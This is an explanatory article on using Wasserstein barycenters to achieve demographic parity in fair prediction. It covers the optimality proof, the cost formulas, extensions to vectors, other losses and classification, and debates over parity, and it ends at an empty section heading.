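# Wasserstein Barycenters for Fair Prediction and the Difficulty of Computing Them in High Dimensions

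## Groups, predictions and the average of several distributions

A Wasserstein barycenter is an average of several probability distributions, roughly as 50 is the average of 40 and 60. A predictor trained on past data often gives one group of people higher scores than another. One approach in fair machine learning is to adjust the scores so that they have the same distribution in every group. Using the barycenter as that common distribution changes the original predictions least, as measured by squared distance.

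*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with salaries. A candidate has features $X$ (the contents of a CV), belongs to a group $S$ and would earn a market salary $Y$. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional mean, $f^*(x,s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, S=s]$. If the market underpays a minority, $f^*$ reproduces the underpayment, and its predictions cluster at lower values for the minority than for the majority. An employer who wants to replace the two groups' distributions of predicted salaries with a single distribution must decide which one to use.

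The sensitive attribute is the characteristic $S$ that defines the groups, such as sex or ethnic origin. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, write that it should not play a decisive role in the decision, for legal, ethical or practical reasons. The base predictor is the predictor before any fairness correction, ideally $f^*$ itself. The group-conditional distribution $\mu_s$ is the distribution of the base predictor's predictions within group $s$, and $p_s$ is that group's share of the population.

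Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires a predictor $g$ to have the same distribution of predictions in every group. In symbols, for every pair of groups $s$ and $s'$,

$$\sup_t \left| P(g(X,S) \le t \mid S=s) - P(g(X,S) \le t \mid S=s') \right| = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition requires only equal acceptance rates. For a salary prediction, it requires the same fraction of each group to fall below any given figure. Exact parity can reduce accuracy too much, so recent work such as *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) relaxes the condition to a chosen tolerance.

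### Two shortcuts that fall short

A simple fix is to equalise the group averages. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) illustrates this with motor-insurance data on 7,973 men and 4,464 women who are main drivers. The average chance of a claim is 8.67% overall, 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women. Raising every woman's premium by about 6% and cutting every man's by 3% closes the gap in the averages. Researchers call this equality of averages weak demographic parity, as opposed to the strong form defined above.

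Groups with the same average prediction can still have very different distributions. For example, two groups' predicted salaries might both follow bell curves with a mean of 50,000, but with standard deviations of 5,000 and 15,000. A lender who requires a salary of 60,000 would then accept about 2% of the first group and 25% of the second. Multiplying one group's predictions by a constant does not fix this, because it scales the mean and the standard deviation together.

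Another simple fix is to delete the sensitive attribute from the data. Xu and Strohmer (2022) note in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* that this eliminates direct discrimination but leaves indirect discrimination in place. Other features carry the same information. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of the American "residential security maps" of the 1930s, which outlined in red the neighbourhoods that lenders should avoid. Decades later, sociologists compared the maps with census data and found that the red areas had a high proportion of Black residents. An insurer who prices by the condition of the neighbourhood can therefore charge by ethnic origin without recording it. This is called disparate impact in American law, a concept that dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer who hired on intelligence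 tests and high-school diplomas, both correlated with race.

We can measure how much the remaining features reveal about a person's group by the lowest error a classifier can achieve when it guesses the group from them. The error is the average of the error rates in the two groups, so random guessing gives one half. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) proved in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* that the lowest achievable error is $\tfrac12(1 - d_{TV})$. Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A classifier can therefore do better than random guessing unless the features have the same distribution in both groups, which is rare in real data.

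A linear model shows both failures in one formula. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, consider predictions $\langle x, \beta\rangle + \gamma s + \beta_0$, where the features follow a normal distribution with mean $m_s$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_s$ in group $s$. The total departure from parity comes to

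$$\gamma^2\mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Var}(\langle m_S,\beta\rangle) + 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,\langle m_S,\beta\rangle) + \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma_S\, \beta}\right).$$

Setting $\gamma$ to zero stops the model from using the attribute and removes the terms that contain $\gamma$, but the differences in feature means and feature spread remain. (Retraining the model without the attribute also changes $\beta$, usually because correlated features partly substitute for the attribute.) Equalising the average predictions removes every term except the last, the difference in spread.

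### Moving one distribution onto another

Since neither shortcut works, the correction has to act on whole distributions, which requires a way to measure the distance between them. For example, one group of three people might have predicted salaries of 30, 40 and 50 thousand, and another group of three might have 40, 60 and 80 thousand.

A coupling is a way of pairing the mass of one distribution with the mass of another. Pairing the two groups in order of salary gives 30 with 40, 40 with 60 and 50 with 80. The squared gaps are 100, 400 and 900, with an average of 467. Pairing them in reverse order gives an average of 1,000. No pairing does better than the ordered one, so 467 is the squared Wasserstein distance between the groups, and the distance itself is about 21.6 thousand. For general distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, with $\Pi(\mu,\nu)$ the set of all couplings between them,

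$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\gamma\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)} \int \|x-y\|^2 \, d\gamma(x,y).$$

The subscript 2 means that distances are squared. For two bell curves on the line, the formula reduces to $(m_0-m_1)^2 + (\sigma_0-\sigma_1)^2$, where $m$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The lender's two groups have the same mean but standard deviations of 5,000 and 15,000, so the distance between them is 10,000. Demographic parity holds exactly when the distance between every pair of groups is zero.

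Del Barrio and colleagues accept that total variation is arguably the more natural distance, because it is directly linked to whether anyone can guess the group, but it is hard to compute with. It also ignores how far mass has to move. Two groups with no salaries in common are at the maximum distance of 1 whether their salaries differ by a cent or by a fortune.

A coupling may split the mass at one point among several destinations, and it has to when one group has three members and the other four. A transport map $T$ is a coupling that does not split mass. It sends each point of one distribution to a single point of the other, with the smallest possible average squared distance. Such a map exists, and is essentially unique, whenever the starting distribution has a density. On the line, it preserves rank, so the person at the 70th percentile of one group goes to the 70th percentile of the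 other. The formula is $T = F_1^{-1}\circ F_0$, where $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the cumulative distribution functions of the starting and target groups.

### Barycenter and mixture

The ordinary average of some points is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. Agueh and Carlier (2010), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, carried this description over to distributions by putting the Wasserstein distance in place of the usual one. The Wasserstein barycenter of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ with weights $p_1,\dots,p_k$ is the distribution

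$$\bar\nu \in \arg\min_{\nu} \sum_{s=1}^{k} p_s\, W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu).$$

In the fairness problem, the weights are normally the groups' shares of the population. With equal weights, averaging the ordered pairs from the two groups of three gives the barycenter, a distribution on the values 35, 50 and 65.

Parity alone does not lead to this answer, because any common distribution satisfies it, including the one in which everybody receives the same salary. Another candidate is the mixture, which pools the two groups' predictions. It has some appeal because it is the distribution of salaries the whole population already has. However, giving it to each group requires reassigning salaries partly at random. For example, a coin toss would decide whether the person on 30 gets 30 or 40.

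| Common distribution | Salaries (thousands) | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Same salary for all | 50 | 267 |
| Mixture | 30, 40, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 183 |
| Barycenter | 35, 50, 65 | 117 |

The average salary is 50 in every row. Barycenters generally preserve the overall average, which matters to an insurer because its premiums must still cover total claims after the correction.

With bell curves the contrast is easier to picture. Let predicted salaries have means of 40,000 and 60,000 in two equally large groups, with a standard deviation of 5,000 in both. Their mixture has two humps and a valley at 50,000; only about 16% of people fall between 45,000 and 55,000. The barycenter is a single bell centred on 50,000, again with a standard deviation of 5,000, and about 68% of people fall in that range. Backhoff-Veraguas, Fontbona and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Learning with Wasserstein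 Barycenters*, describe the two operations as vertical and horizontal averaging. A mixture averages the heights of the curves at each salary. A barycenter averages positions along the salary axis, and so keeps the shape that the groups have in common. (The two humps appear only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. Closer together, the equal bells merge into one broad hump, which is still wider than the barycenter.)

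When the bell curves differ in width, the barycenter averages their standard deviations as well as their means. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) gives an invented example in which women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. The correction preserves rank within each group, so a man with 500 and a woman with 750, who are both two standard deviations above their own group's mean, both end up with 625.

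The barycenter is unique if at least one of the distributions has a density, or if the distributions are all on the line. Otherwise it may not be. For example, if one group's mass is on two opposite corners of a square and the other group's is on the remaining two, each corner of one group is equally far from both corners of the other. There are therefore several best couplings, and each leads to a different barycenter.

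### Where the idea came from

Agueh and Carlier were motivated by matching and pricing problems in mathematical economics, not by fairness, and they mention image processing as another use. Their 2011 paper extended Robert McCann's interpolation between two distributions to any number of distributions. They proved that the barycenter exists, found when it is unique, and worked out the cases of distributions on the line and normal distributions.

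Feldman and colleagues approached fairness from the legal side. Their method "repairs" a data set before anyone trains a model on it. One feature at a time, it moves each group's values, rank by rank, to a common distribution that lies between the groups' own. They used the order-1 distance, which averages plain distances instead of squared ones, so their target was a "median" of the groups' distributions. Del Barrio and colleagues then repaired whole feature vectors at once, with the order-2 barycenter as the target. Later papers usually cite the 2019 version of this work under the name of a co-author, Paula Gordaliza. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) credits them with the first use of Wasserstein barycenters for fairness in machine learning. That seems right for order 2, though Feldman's median distribution is already a kind of barycenter.

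In 2020, Chzhen et al. and Le Gouic et al. independently took the barycenter of the predictions instead of the data and proved that it gives the most accurate prediction possible under demographic parity.

### Which dimension matters

A salary model may use thousands of features, but it predicts one number per person. The distributions $\mu_s$ to be averaged are distributions of that number, so they are one-dimensional and sorting is enough to find their barycenter. Correcting a trained model's predictions in this way is called post-processing, and its difficulty depends on the dimension of the output. Most of the fairness literature covers this easy case. *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter* (2024) reviews a series of papers on classification and regression, all with a one-dimensional response.

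Pre-processing corrects the data before training, and repairing 50 features jointly requires a barycenter in 50 dimensions. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) tests a variant that averages the joint distributions of features and outcome, which adds the outcome's dimension to the total.

Repairing each feature separately, as Feldman and colleagues did, replaces one hard problem with 50 easy ones, but it leaves the relations between features unchanged. Suppose two features each follow the same standard bell curve in both groups, with a correlation of 0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other. Neither feature needs repair on its own, but a model that adds them produces scores three times as widely spread in one group as in the other, so parity fails.

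Post-processing has the same difficulty when the output is a vector, such as a salary and a bonus, or an image. Xu and Strohmer point out that the usual method inverts a cumulative distribution function, and that this inverse does not extend to higher dimensions, where points have no single sorted order. Unless P = NP, no efficient general method can compute the barycenter for many groups in many dimensions.

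## Why the barycenter is the most accurate prediction under demographic parity

Of all the common distributions that satisfy demographic parity, the Wasserstein barycenter gives the lowest mean squared error. Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues proved this for a base predictor $f^*$ equal to the conditional mean, when each group-conditional distribution $\mu_s$ has a density and a finite variance:

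$$\min_{g \text{ fair}} \mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2 \;-\; \mathbb{E}(Y-f^*)^2 \;=\; \min_{\nu} \sum_{s} p_s\, W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu).$$

The left-hand side is the increase in the best predictor's mean squared error under demographic parity. The barycenter attains the minimum on the right-hand side by definition. The most accurate fair predictor is $g^*(x,s) = T_s(f^*(x,s))$, where $T_s$ is the transport map from $\mu_s$ to the barycenter.

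### The proof

The first step splits the error of any predictor $g$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2 = \mathbb{E}(Y-f^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}(f^*-g)^2.$$

There is no cross term because $Y-f^*$ averages to zero among people with the same features and group, while $f^*-g$ is the same for all of them. For example, suppose half the candidates with a certain CV earn 38 thousand and half earn 42 thousand, so $f^*$ is 40. Predicting 43 gives squared errors of 25 and 1, which average 13. Of this, 4 comes from the spread in salaries, which no predictor can avoid, and 9 is the squared distance from 43 to 40. Since the unavoidable part is the same for every predictor, the most accurate fair predictor is the one closest to $f^*$.

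The second step gives a lower bound. Take any predictor $g$ that satisfies parity, and let $\nu$ be its distribution, which is the same in every group. Each person in group $s$ has a base prediction and a fair prediction. The base predictions follow $\mu_s$ and the fair ones follow $\nu$, so together they form a coupling of $\mu_s$ and $\nu$. The squared Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared gap over all couplings, and therefore

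$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f^*-g)^2 \mid S=s\right] \ge W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu).$$

Averaging over the groups with weights $p_s$ shows that the distance between $g$ and $f^*$ is at least the weighted sum for $\nu$, which is at least the weighted sum for the barycenter.

The last step is to find a predictor that reaches this bound. Because $\mu_s$ has a density, there is an optimal transport map $T_s$ from $\mu_s$ to the barycenter. Applying $T_s$ to the base predictions in each group $s$ gives every group the same distribution, so parity holds. The average squared change in group $s$ equals the squared distance from $\mu_s$ to the barycenter, so both inequalities become equalities.

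The features are not used after the first step, so two people in the same group with the same base prediction receive the same fair prediction, even if their CVs are very different.

The lower bound also holds if $\nu$ differs from group to group. Le Gouic and colleagues use this to extend the result to any requirement that depends only on the distribution of predictions within each group, such as a limit on the differences between group averages. The increase in mean squared error is then the smallest weighted sum of squared distances from the $\mu_s$ to any set of distributions that meets the requirement.

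### The cost with two groups

With two groups, the barycenter has a simple description. The transport map from one group to the other pairs their members, and both members of a pair receive the weighted average of their two base predictions, with the groups' population shares as weights. A member of group 1 therefore moves a fraction $p_2$ of the gap between them, and a member of group 2 moves a fraction $p_1$. The cost of parity is

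$$p_1\, p_2^2\, W_2^2(\mu_1,\mu_2) + p_2\, p_1^2\, W_2^2(\mu_1,\mu_2) = p_1 p_2\, W_2^2(\mu_1,\mu_2).$$

For the two groups of three people in the previous section, the squared distance was 467 and each group's share was one half, so the added mean squared error is ½ × ½ × 467, or about 117, as in the table there.

For bell curves, the cost is $p_1p_2(m_1-m_2)^2 + p_1p_2(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. Equalising only the averages costs the first term, and full parity adds the second.

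The product $p_1p_2$ is largest, at 0.25, when the groups are equally large, and it approaches zero as one group shrinks. Parity for a small minority therefore hardly affects the overall error, but it can change the minority's own predictions a lot. In the earlier example of equally wide bell curves with means of 40,000 and 60,000, suppose the lower-paid group makes up only 5% of the population. The barycenter then has a mean of 59,000, so every prediction for the minority rises by 19,000 and every prediction for the majority falls by 1,000. The minority accounts for 95% of the added squared error, because each group's share of that error equals the other group's share of the population.

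Whether this is bad for the minority depends on why the predictions differ. If the market underpays the minority, raising their predictions by 19,000 is the purpose of the correction. If the model predicts the right dose of a drug, the same correction would put nearly all the new errors on the smaller group, and an overall error rate would not show this.

Chzhen and colleagues also work out what parity costs an employer in wages. For one matched pair, the extra pay is $p_2-p_1$ times the gap between the majority member's salary and the minority member's. In the example, two people who would have earned 100,000 together now earn 118,000. But if the employer's workforce has the same composition as the population, the total payroll does not rise, because there are 19 majority members for each minority member, and their cuts of 1,000 each pay for the minority member's raise.

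Data on violent crime in 1,994 American communities allow a rough check of the formula. Chzhen and colleagues divided the communities into two groups by the percentage of Black residents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean crime rate was 0.35 in one group of 970 communities and 0.13 in the other 1,024. The squared Wasserstein distance is at least the squared difference in means, so parity should raise the mean squared error by at least $0.25 \times 0.22^2 \approx 0.012$. After the barycenter correction, the error rose by 0.013 for a random forest (from 0.020), by 0.010 for a kernel method (from 0.024) and by 0.008 for a linear model (from 0.033). The two smaller increases do not contradict the theorem, because it assumes a perfect base predictor and exact parity, and the corrected models still had Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances of about 0.1.

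More data cannot remove the error that exact parity adds. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, measure a predictor's unfairness by the barycenter's weighted sum of squared distances, so the added error equals the unfairness of $f^*$. They proved that any method that learns from data and satisfies parity with high probability must have an excess error at least this large. In a linear model with $p$ features, $K$ groups, $n$ observations and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the ordinary estimation error is of the order of $\sigma^2(p+K)/n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows.

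### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proof requires access to group membership because the correction applies a different map $T_s$ to each group. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) compares prediction with and without this access. In its example, the features follow a normal distribution in both groups, with different means and with twice the variance in the second group. If the conditional mean is linear in the features within each group, the most accurate fair predictor with access to group membership is also linear within each group. Without that access, any non-constant linear rule produces more widely spread predictions in the second group, so the only linear rule that satisfies parity gives everybody the same prediction.

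Assuming densities guarantees that transport maps exist. For single-number predictions, a weaker assumption is enough. Chzhen and Schreuder assume in their minimax paper only that no single value has a positive share of the predictions. Even this can fail, for example with a decision tree, which gives the same prediction to everyone in a leaf. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a base prediction of 40, while half of group 2 has 40 and the other half has 60. If the groups are equally large, the barycenter puts half its mass on 40 and half on 50. Since everyone in group 1 has the same base prediction, it can't determine which of them get 50.

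Le Gouic and colleagues show that the optimal predictor can make this choice at random. In the example, parity then adds 50 to the mean squared error, which is still $p_1p_2W_2^2$. If everyone in group 1 also has the same features, a predictor without randomness must give them all the same salary, and under parity everyone in group 2 must get that salary too. The best single salary is 45, which adds 75 to the error. Randomising is therefore more accurate on average, but an employer may find it hard to defend giving identical candidates different salaries at random.

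The remaining assumption is that the base predictor is the conditional mean. Any real model $\hat f$ only estimates it. The correction still produces parity, because it depends only on the distributions of the model's own predictions. These have to be estimated too, but Chzhen and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds for any model and any data. If the smaller group's sample contains $N$ people, whose outcomes need not be known, the expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two groups' corrected predictions is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$. For 10,000 people, that is 0.06. (Their method adds a tiny amount of random noise to the predictions to break ties.)

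Accuracy is less certain because, as Xu and Strohmer point out, the correction in practice finds the fair predictor closest to $\hat f$, which need not be the one closest to $f^*$. For example, suppose the conditional mean is 50 for everyone, and the model underestimates one of two equally large groups by 10. The correction replaces the predictions of 40 and 50 with 45. This reduces the avoidable squared error from 50 to 25, so parity improves accuracy here, but the best fair prediction is 50, which no correction could have found from the model's predictions alone.

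If the model is close to $f^*$, its correction is close to $g^*$. Chzhen and colleagues bound the average distance between the correction and $g^*$ by a constant times the largest of the estimation errors in the model, the distributions and the group shares. Their proof requires the density of the base predictions to lie between two positive constants, which rules out bell curves. They believe a weaker condition could replace the lower limit. In their experiments, the method performed well across varied data sets.

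### Predictions that are vectors

The proof also works when each prediction is a vector, such as a salary and a bonus. Xu and Strohmer proved the result for any finite dimension, with the squared length of a vector replacing the square of a number. The lowest possible loss under parity is again the unavoidable loss plus the barycenter's weighted sum. The best fair predictor is unique if the group-conditional distributions have densities and finite second moments. In higher dimensions, it is not enough that no single point has positive mass. For example, mass on a line segment midway between two parallel segments has to split between them. Xu and Strohmer also cover sensitive attributes with a continuum of values, such as age, by replacing the sum over groups with an integral.

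Parity for vectors applies to the joint distribution, so it can add more error than parity for each component. Suppose the components of a prediction are the earlier pair of standard bell curves, with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 in the two groups. Correcting them separately adds no error, because each component already has the same distribution in both groups. Along the two diagonals, however, the standard deviations are 1.34 and 0.45 in one group and the reverse in the other. Each diagonal contributes $(1.34-0.45)^2 = 0.8$ to the squared distance between the groups, for a total of 1.6. With equal groups, joint parity adds 0.4 to the mean squared error.

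For two groups, the formula $p_1p_2W_2^2(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ holds in any dimension. For more than two groups on the line, the increase in mean squared error is the sum of $p_sp_tW_2^2(\mu_s,\mu_t)$ over all pairs of groups. This works because pairing by rank is consistent across groups. If A's median member is paired with B's, and B's with C's, then A's is also paired with C's.

In the plane, the best pairings between groups can conflict. Take a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, and let three equally large groups each occupy two opposite corners. The best pairing between any two groups joins neighbouring corners. Following these pairings from one corner of group A through B and C leads back to A's other corner, so no single matching of all three groups can include them all. The sum over pairs gives 0.33, but the lowest value a joint matching can achieve is 0.56. With many groups, the computational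 difficulty lies in finding the best joint matching.

### Losses other than squared error

Squared error suits a target that is an average, but an analyst may want a loss that is less sensitive to outliers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, extend the theorem to a broad class of losses. They assume that two people with the same value of $f^*$ face the same distribution of outcomes, whatever their features and group. The expected loss from predicting $q$ for someone with $f^*=x$ then depends only on $x$ and $q$, and this loss, $C(x,q)$, replaces the squared distance in the barycenter problem.

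They also require $\partial^2 C/\partial x\,\partial q < 0$, which means that raising a prediction is more worthwhile for people with a higher $f^*$. Under this condition, the best fair predictor preserves rank within each group and gives people at the same rank in different groups the same prediction. If $x_s$ is the base prediction at a given rank in group $s$, the fair prediction at that rank is the $q$ that minimises

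$$\sum_s p_s\, C(x_s,q).$$

For squared loss, the answer is the weighted average of the $x_s$, as in the original theorem. The answer is the same for cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, and for an insurer who models the number of claims with a Poisson distribution and fits the expected number by maximum likelihood.

Under absolute error, the best fair prediction at a given rank is instead the median of a mixture of the groups' outcome distributions at that rank, which generally has no closed form. For example, suppose the base predictions at some rank are 40 in a group with 70% of the population and 60 in the other group, and outcomes vary around them with a standard deviation of 5. Squared error gives a fair prediction of 46. If the outcomes are normally distributed, absolute error gives about 42.8, which is much closer to the larger group's value.

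The assumption about outcomes excludes, for instance, two occupations with the same expected salary but different spreads. The original theorem does not require this assumption, because under squared loss the spread adds the same amount to the error of every predictor.

### Scores and decisions in binary classification

When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, the conditional mean is a probability. The theorem applies unchanged when this probability is used as a score, so the barycenter gives the most accurate fair score. However, a lender eventually has to accept or reject each applicant, and parity for decisions requires only equal acceptance rates. Le Gouic and colleagues caution that their theorem does not directly give the accuracy lost by requiring parity for decisions, because it compares a fair predictor with $f^*$, which is a probability, not a decision.

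Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) proved in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* that the lender makes the fewest wrong decisions under parity by computing the fair score and accepting everyone whose fair score is at least one half. Their proof assumes that each group's scores have a continuous distribution on an interval.

If the lender accepts the same fraction of each group, it does best to accept the borrowers in each group with the highest repayment probabilities. Accepting a borrower who repays with probability $q$ is correct with probability $q$, and rejecting them is correct with probability $1-q$, so accepting raises the chance of a correct decision by $2q-1$. The lender should therefore raise the acceptance rate until the borrowers at the margin have an average repayment probability of one half, with the groups weighted by size.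 Because these borrowers all have the same rank within their groups, this average is their common score in the barycenter.

For example, suppose repayment probabilities are uniform between 0.1 and 0.7 in one group and between 0.3 and 0.9 in another of equal size. Without parity, the lender accepts everyone above 0.5, which is 33% of the first group and 67% of the second, and 33.3% of decisions are wrong. The fair scores are uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 in both groups. If the lender applies the 0.5 threshold to these scores, it accepts half of each group, which is equivalent to using thresholds of 0.4 for the first group and 0.6 for the second on the original probabilities. The error rate rises to 35.0%.

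Gaucher and colleagues also proved that parity increases the error rate by at most the square root of the increase in the scores' mean squared error. In the example this limit is 10 percentage points, far above the actual increase of 1.7. Most score changes do not move a borrower across the threshold, and those that do affect borrowers for whom either decision is nearly as likely to be right.

One objection to demographic parity is that a lender could satisfy it by approving minority applicants carelessly, and their defaults would then seem to justify the original prejudice. Xu and Strohmer reply that the most accurate fair rule rules this out, because it selects the best-qualified members of every group. That depends on the quality of the scores, since a model that ranks minority applicants poorly will still choose poorly among them.

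The same fair score also works for other performance measures, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted borrowers who repay with the share of repaying borrowers who are accepted. Gaucher and colleagues show that the fair rule with the highest F1 score also accepts everyone whose fair score $g^*$ is above a single threshold $\theta$, where $\theta$ solves $\theta\, P(Y=1) = \mathbb{E}\max(g^*-\theta,0)$. In the example, the threshold is about 0.35, and the lender accepts 76% of each group.

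Sometimes the threshold is unknown when the model is built, or changes later. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) therefore require equal acceptance rates at every threshold. They call this strong demographic parity, and it is the same as demographic parity for the score. A lender who wants the fewest wrong decisions can adopt this stricter requirement without making more of them, because the best rule under equal acceptance rates already comes from a fair score.

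Jiang and colleagues, however, use a different barycenter because they want to change as few of the model's decisions as possible. A decision changes only when the threshold falls between the old score and the new one. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that a decision changes is the absolute difference between the two scores. The order-1 barycenter, the "median" that Feldman and colleagues used to repair data, therefore changes the fewest decisions on average.

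For two groups of unequal size, the order-1 barycenter is the larger group's distribution, so the larger group keeps its scores and only the smaller group's scores change to match. The order-2 barycenter changes both groups' scores. For two groups of equal size, the order-1 barycenter is not unique, because every distribution that lies between the two groups' distributions at every rank has the same minimal total distance to them.

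## Choosing how much parity to require and whether group membership may be used

The barycenter is the most accurate way to satisfy demographic parity. An employer or lender still has to decide whether parity is the right requirement, how strictly to apply it, and whether a prediction may depend on a person's group. The law often settles the last question.

### Objections to parity, and replies

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three examples of decisions that satisfy parity but are plainly unfair. In the first, the most talented students of one group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the other group does the reverse. An organisation that looks for talent among economists can hire the same fraction of both groups and still get the wrong people from one of them. In the second, a firm invites enough minority candidates to interview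 to pass an audit, but chooses them with little care. In the third, an advertiser shows an advertisement equally often to both groups, but picks minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who are very unlikely to. Nearly everyone who clicks then belongs to the minority.

Xu and Strohmer respond to the problem of careless selection by arguing that the most accurate fair rule chooses well within every group. This covers the interviewing example. It also covers the recruiter, because $f^*$ uses group membership and can rank engineers first in one group and economists first in the other. But the argument applies only to people who are trying to be accurate. A regulator who checks only parity will pass the careless firm too, so an audit also has to measure accuracy within each group.

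The problem in the advertising example remains unsolved. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for disparities that stay hidden when an auditor checks only a few predefined groups. Suppose half the applicants are women and half of each sex are over 40. A firm that accepts every older woman and every younger man, and nobody else, accepts half of each sex and half of each age group. The barycenter correction does not repair such disparities, because it preserves rank within each group. If older women have the lowest scores among women before the correction, they still have the lowest afterwards.

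The obvious remedy is to treat each combination of attributes as a separate group. The theorem allows any number of groups, but the groups quickly become small. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 groups, so in a sample of 10,000 people the smallest group has at most about 310. With 310 people, the guarantee of $6/\sqrt{N+1}$ on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is about 0.34, which is nearly useless. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* points out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup of people it misclassifies. We therefore cannot demand parity for every conceivable subgroup, and someone has to choose the groups in advance.

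A more basic objection applies when the groups differ in the true outcome. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan. A lender with perfect foresight would accept exactly those people, which would violate parity. If the lender instead accepts the same share $a$ of each group, as parity requires, at least $|a-0.7|$ of the decisions in the first group are wrong and at least $|a-0.3|$ in the second. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.4, however good the model is. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves this bound in general and warns that the overall error rate can stay small while a minority suffers a large error.

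Parity also conflicts with two other common definitions of fairness. Separation requires that scores have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports that for a yes-or-no outcome, parity is compatible with separation only if the groups have equal outcome rates or the score is unrelated to the outcome, and with sufficiency only if the outcome rates are equal.

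Both results have short proofs. Under separation, the scores of people who repay have the same distribution $F_1$ in every group, and the scores of people who default have the same distribution $F_0$. A group in which a share $b$ repays therefore has the score distribution $bF_1 + (1-b)F_0$. Two groups with different values of $b$ can have the same distribution only if $F_1 = F_0$, in which case the score carries no information about repayment. Under sufficiency, people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group, so groups with the same distribution of scores must have the same overall repayment rate.

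The failure of sufficiency matters to anyone who reads a fair score as a probability. In the earlier lending example, repayment probabilities ran from 0.1 to 0.7 in the first group and from 0.3 to 0.9 in the second, and the fair scores ran from 0.2 to 0.8. A fair score of 0.5 then means a 40% chance of repayment in the first group and 60% in the second. A lender who sets interest rates by the fair score will charge the first group too little and the second too much.

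How serious this is depends on how far one trusts the recorded outcome. Dwork and colleagues describe a rationale for affirmative action in which measured qualifications understate the potential of people who had less access to resources, so it is appropriate to compare the strongest members of one group with the strongest of the other. Matching by rank makes this comparison. As in the earlier examples, it is better suited to correcting unfairly low salaries than to setting drug doses. Charpentier and colleagues mention two objections that data cannot settle. One is that groups have no moral standing, so only individuals who have suffered specific harm deserve compensation. The other is that a society should distribute its goods by merit.

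Dropping parity also has risks. Dwork and colleagues consider a minority that makes up 10% of the population. Low credit scores are equally numerous in both groups, but they belong to 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. A hostile lender could show everyone with a low score an advertisement designed to drive customers away. The lender would lose 90% of its minority customers and 10% of its majority customers, even though it treated everyone with the same credit score alike.

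Their compromise is to match minority members with majority members so that the average distance between matches is as small as possible, then give each minority member the treatment their matches receive. This produces parity and still treats similar people within the same group similarly. It gives up only similar treatment across groups. The barycenter correction makes much the same trade but adjusts predictions for both groups instead of one.

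Another objection to moving both groups is that it can level down, which means achieving parity by making the better-off group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) shows this on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year. As the paper's classifiers approach parity, the advantaged group's selection rate keeps falling. It also tests setting a minimum selection rate for every group instead. As the minimum rises, the disadvantaged group's rate rises until it matches the other group's, and then both rise together.

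When salary predictions are adjusted for parity, the weights in the barycenter determine how far each group's predictions move. Chzhen and Schreuder compare weights proportional to group size, equal weights and weights inversely proportional to group size. In the earlier example, where a minority of 5% has a mean of 40,000 and the majority has a mean of 60,000, proportional weights give a common mean of 59,000, equal weights 50,000 and inverse weights 41,000. Inverse weights therefore lower the predicted salaries of 95% of the population by 19,000.

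Putting all the weight on the better-paid group levels up completely, so nobody's prediction falls, but the average prediction and the squared error both rise. If the better-paid group has population share $p$, levelling up adds $1/p$ times as much squared error as the ordinary barycenter. This is twice as much for equal groups, but only about 5% more when the better-paid group is 95% of the population. An employer with a small underpaid minority can therefore avoid levelling down with little more error than the ordinary barycenter adds, although the total payroll goes up.

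### How much disparity to allow

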